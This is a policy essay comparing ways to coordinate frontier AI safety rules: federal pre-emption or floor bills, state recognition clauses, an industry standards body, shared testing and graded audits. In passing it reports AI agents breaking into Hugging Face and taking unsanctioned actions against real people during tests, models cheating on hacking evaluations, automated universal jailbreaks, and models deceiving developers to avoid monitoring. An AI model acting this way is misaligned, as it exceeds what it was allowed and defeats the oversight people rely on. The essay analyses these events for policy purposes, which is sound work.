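OpenAI's plan shows how a single law could go wrong. It would have developers report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment. A law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, and the states could not have filled the gap until Congress amended the law. The plan is only an outline, and it asks for outside assessments of models that companies use internally. But OpenAI knows more about its own testing than most legislators do, and the reporting requirement it proposed still left out incidents during testing before deployment.

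That same month, Congress considered broad pre-emption in the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because its pre-emption was so sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told CQ-Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

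### A federal minimum that states can exceed

The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, narrowed it in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, while mostly leaving states in charge of how people use AI.

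The July bill also let state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. Developers would have had one set of rules but several possible enforcers, which would have offered some protection if federal enforcement weakened.

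Trahan later revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would displace stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
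| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its sponsors call the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

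A federal floor saves less duplicated work than pre-emption, because developers must still check every state for stricter rules. They could usually just meet the strictest rule, but it isn't always clear which rule that is. Suppose Illinois requires a private evaluator and a federal law puts government evaluators inside the company. A developer might argue that the federal rule is stricter and makes the Illinois one unnecessary, while Illinois might argue that a second, private opinion adds protection. A court would have to decide unless Congress did so in advance.

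The proposals also differ over who should invent the tests. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, about the June draft, argues for private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, makes a similar case in a statement that Capitol Releases published. He expects fixed rules to fall behind the technology, and wants verifiers to compete while remaining accountable for real outcomes.

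Several verifiers could well find better tests than one office would. However, developers could choose lenient verifiers, whose mistakes about catastrophic risks might never be discovered. Government licensing of verifiers helps only if the licensing office can tell good tests from bad ones, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from the verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier companies, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

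The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on developers for future contracts, but they would still answer to politicians. CAISI is part of NIST, which is already rewriting its AI framework on White House instructions. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

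None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the current Congress ends a month later, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, but the Trump administration has wanted federal law to pre-empt state laws, and all three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force.

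### Accepting another government's rules

California's SB 53 contains a smaller remedy that doesn't require anyone to give up power. The state's emergency office can accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own. It can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose, and a developer opts in by declaring that it will follow the designated document.

If a developer opts in to a federal requirement that California has accepted, breaking that requirement also breaks California law. This matters most for guidance, which normally has no legal force. If the federal task force on AI published guidance on reporting breaches and California accepted it, a developer that opted in would face state penalties for not following it.

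California's emergency office may designate a federal document that companies can follow instead of the state's rule on reporting AI incidents. The office must withdraw the designation if the document stops being strict enough, so the state can reverse its decision without waiting for Congress. However, this option covers only incident reports, and the office doesn't have to use it. Federal agencies could similarly reuse one another's cloud security reviews, but they often chose to repeat the work. California's office would also have to judge whether two differently worded rules are equivalent, with few specialists to help it.

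The clause could do more if other governments adopted it. If New York and Illinois agreed to recognise the same federal document, a developer could satisfy three states with one report, and each state could still leave the arrangement. A company would gain nothing by picking the weakest of the three, since all would hold it to the same document.

### A body run by the developers

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea of their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it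 by early 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

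The proposed AI authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. The comparison makes the AI plan look stronger than it is. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company that disliked one of the new authority's rulings could apparently resign and keep selling its models, since nobody has yet explained what enforcement powers the authority would have.

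Hassabis argues that most of the money will have to come from industry, because the body needs very good specialists and a great deal of computing power. Those resources would give it an advantage over a state emergency office. Industry funding also gives the companies influence, though not necessarily control. New York will charge developers for its AI office, and a developer that dislikes the office's conclusions can't cut its payment in response. A voluntary body would need a similar guarantee, such as several years' funding in advance.

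The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A required set of tests costing $5 million would take 5% of annual revenue from a company earning $100 million and 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. An AI authority's founders could set such a requirement in good faith and still push out competitors. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry ones, and an AI authority could adopt the same rule immediately.

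An industry body could revise its standards in weeks, which no legislature can do, but it could also weaken them that quickly, as several developers have done with their own frameworks. It would save the most work if governments accepted its tests and audits, but they have little reason to accept results from a body they don't oversee.

### Shared methods without a mandate

Britain's AI Security Institute is trying to improve practice without setting rules. Its October post, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, describes the challenges facing frontier companies, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will help develop them. Because the institute can't require companies to adopt these practices, they can immediately drop one that turns out to be wrong, though they can also ignore a sound but expensive one.

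The institute depends on developers for access to their models, much of it through voluntary partnerships. It has still published unwelcome results. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A developer could limit the institute's access next time in retaliation, and other governments would also lose the benefit of its testing.

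AISI also shares work directly with other governments. It worked with CAISI to test the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and an international network of such institutes met in Seoul to compare methods. A joint test saves more specialist time than a common form does, and each government can still judge the results for itself.

Audits could become comparable in a similar way. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from the first, where auditors examine a system for a limited time, to the fourth, where they continuously verify a company's claims using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper suggests the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

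The levels describe how much auditors could see and how thoroughly they looked, so people can agree on them without first agreeing on the right tests. Today, "independently audited" might mean a week of interviews or six months with full access to a company's systems. Levels would be especially useful for the auditors that six companies must hire by the end of December, because nobody has said how thorough those audits will be.

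Audit levels can mislead too. Governments lost confidence in Common Criteria certificates partly because the same level meant different things in different places. Customers may also take a high level to mean that a model is safe, when it means only that the auditor looked closely. A thorough audit can find serious problems, so the level is of little use without the findings.

### If the main body is wrong

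The table compares the six designs. The entries are judgements, and a well-written law could improve on some of them.

| Design | Duplicated work removed | Room to revise | Independence from developers | If the main body is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law that pre-empts | Most, within the US | Little, unless an agency sets the details | Good if well funded | States can't fill the gap |
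| Federal floor | Some | Slow federally, faster in states | Depends on who evaluates | States can add rules but can't remove a bad one |
| Recognition of equivalent rules | Some, mainly in reporting | Each government revises its own | No change | A state can withdraw recognition |
| Industry body | Little, unless governments accept its work | Fast, in both directions | Poor | Governments can still act |
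| Shared methods | Some testing, little paperwork | Fast | Fair | Companies can ignore them |
| Graded audits | Some, if others accept the report | Tests can change while levels stay | Depends on who pays | Another auditor can disagree |

If federal law sets only a floor, states can make up for a rule that is too weak but not for one that does harm. If Congress required an unsafe test, or wrote the equivalent of the 90-day password rule into law, a state could add a better rule but couldn't exempt anyone from the bad one.

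Whether several evaluators are safer than one depends on whether their mistakes are independent and whether each can block a release. Suppose one well-staffed office misses 10% of dangerous models. If a government divides the same specialists among five offices, each might miss 40% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about 1% of dangerous models (0.4⁵), but about 41% of safe models will draw an objection from at least one office (1 − 0.9⁵). If every office can block a release, all of those safe models will be blocked.

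If all five offices use the same test or read the same summary from the developer, they will tend to miss the same models. Their combined miss rate could then approach 40%, compared with 10% for the single office. Dividing the specialists therefore makes sense only if the offices work differently.

A reasonable compromise is to let several bodies test a model in different ways while only one decides whether the developer can release it. The deciding body should have to publish a response to any evaluator that disagrees with its decision. OpenAI also wants several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper, though its plan leaves the final decision with the developer.

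### What one official route cost Europe

A single standard-setter can also fail by finishing its standards late. EU product laws often state general requirements and rely on official standards for the details. Regulators presume that a company that follows the standard meets the corresponding part of the law.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures in the hope of having the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

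The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the two organisations writing the standards hadn't finished. The rules will now apply from December 2027, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than planned.

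Companies could legally comply without the standards by showing in some other way that they met the requirements, and the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail. But companies had planned around the standards, and regulators were reluctant to enforce the rules without them, so neither alternative was ready to replace the standards.

The delay did not affect frontier developers, whose duties the Code of Practice spells out. Experts and companies wrote the Code in under a year, and although it was also a little late, it appeared about three weeks before those duties started. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Code concerns a few large developers while the standards must suit thousands of products. The Commission also requested the standards before legislators had finished the Act, so some delay was likely whoever wrote them. Several competing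 bodies might all have been late too, but a law that accepted suitable standards from more than one source could have gone ahead with whichever was ready first.

### What governments could make common now

Governments could agree on what paperwork to require long before they agree on how to test a model, but much of the argument over a single standard-setter treats all standards alike.

Governments could start with a common incident form, one secure place to file it, and a reference number that every authority uses. Without a shared number, three agencies that receive reports of the same break-in may count it as three incidents. Standardising the number early carries little risk, because a much better one is unlikely to emerge soon. Governments could also agree on when an incident counts as discovered, how a developer should identify a model and its version, and which parts of a report must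 stay secret.

Tests are different. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability, so a score may not show what a model can do. It also found that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent can use changes the agent's measured ability and how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. If a law had fixed the old limit, every developer would be running the same misleading test.

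Evaluators have not even settled on a safe way to run tests. During a routine evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI described security changes in October and said that work remained. If a government had required every laboratory to copy AISI's earlier setup, it would have spread the weakness to all of them.

Safeguards may be no more settled. In February, AISI described an automated attack that could produce "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These are methods that get past a model's protections on many requests. Developers also still disagree on whether a capability threshold should depend on what competitors' models can do.

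Congress could therefore put the common form and filing system in a statute and leave the tests to an agency that must review them every year. The agency could require each developer to run one shared test, so that outsiders can compare results, and at least one test from a different evaluator. This would deliberately duplicate some of the testing, where a second opinion is most valuable.

### Shared definitions can hide a risk

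Critics could object that paperwork is less neutral than it looks. A report form must define an incident, and whoever writes the definition must decide which dangers matter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft of the Great American AI Act with the laws in California and New York, and the differences support this objection. The table applies three of these differences to invented cases.

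| Event or risk | California and New York | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer loses control of a model, but nobody is hurt | Not a critical incident on that ground | Can be one, since actual harm isn't necessary |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and this raises catastrophic risk | Critical incident | Not on the list |
| Model could contribute to 60 deaths across many separate incidents | Not a catastrophic risk, because the deaths must come from one incident | Can be a catastrophic risk |

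The states' approach and the federal draft are each stricter about a different risk. Someone who fears models that scheme against their developers would want the states' clause on deception, while someone who expects harm to build up gradually would prefer the federal draft's view of catastrophic risk. This also makes a federal floor hard to apply, because a judge couldn't say which definition was stronger.

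A bad choice could also hide its own effects. Suppose Congress adopted the draft's definition nationwide. After three years, the government might have many reports of models escaping control and almost none of deception. Legislators might then conclude that deception is rare, when developers had never been required to report it.

The best answer to this objection is for the common form to record facts and for each authority to apply its own definition. The form could record what the model did, whether anyone had authorised it, whether the model hid its actions, who was hurt and what the damage cost. A developer would file it whenever an event met any participating authority's definition, and all of those authorities would receive a copy.

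Suppose 30 events in a year meet the states' definition, 40 meet the federal one, and 15 of these meet both. With separate state and federal systems, developers would file 70 reports, even if all the states shared one system. With the common form they would file 55, about a fifth fewer. More importantly, the states would learn about 25 events that their own definition missed, and the federal government would learn about 15. But if one definition were much broader than the rest, the other offices could receive many reports they couldn't use, so they would need a way to sort them.

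The list of questions would still reflect somebody's view of the risk. A form with no question about deception, for example, would discourage developers from mentioning it. But a regulator can add a question, or read the answers to an open-ended one, far more easily than a legislature can amend a statutory definition.
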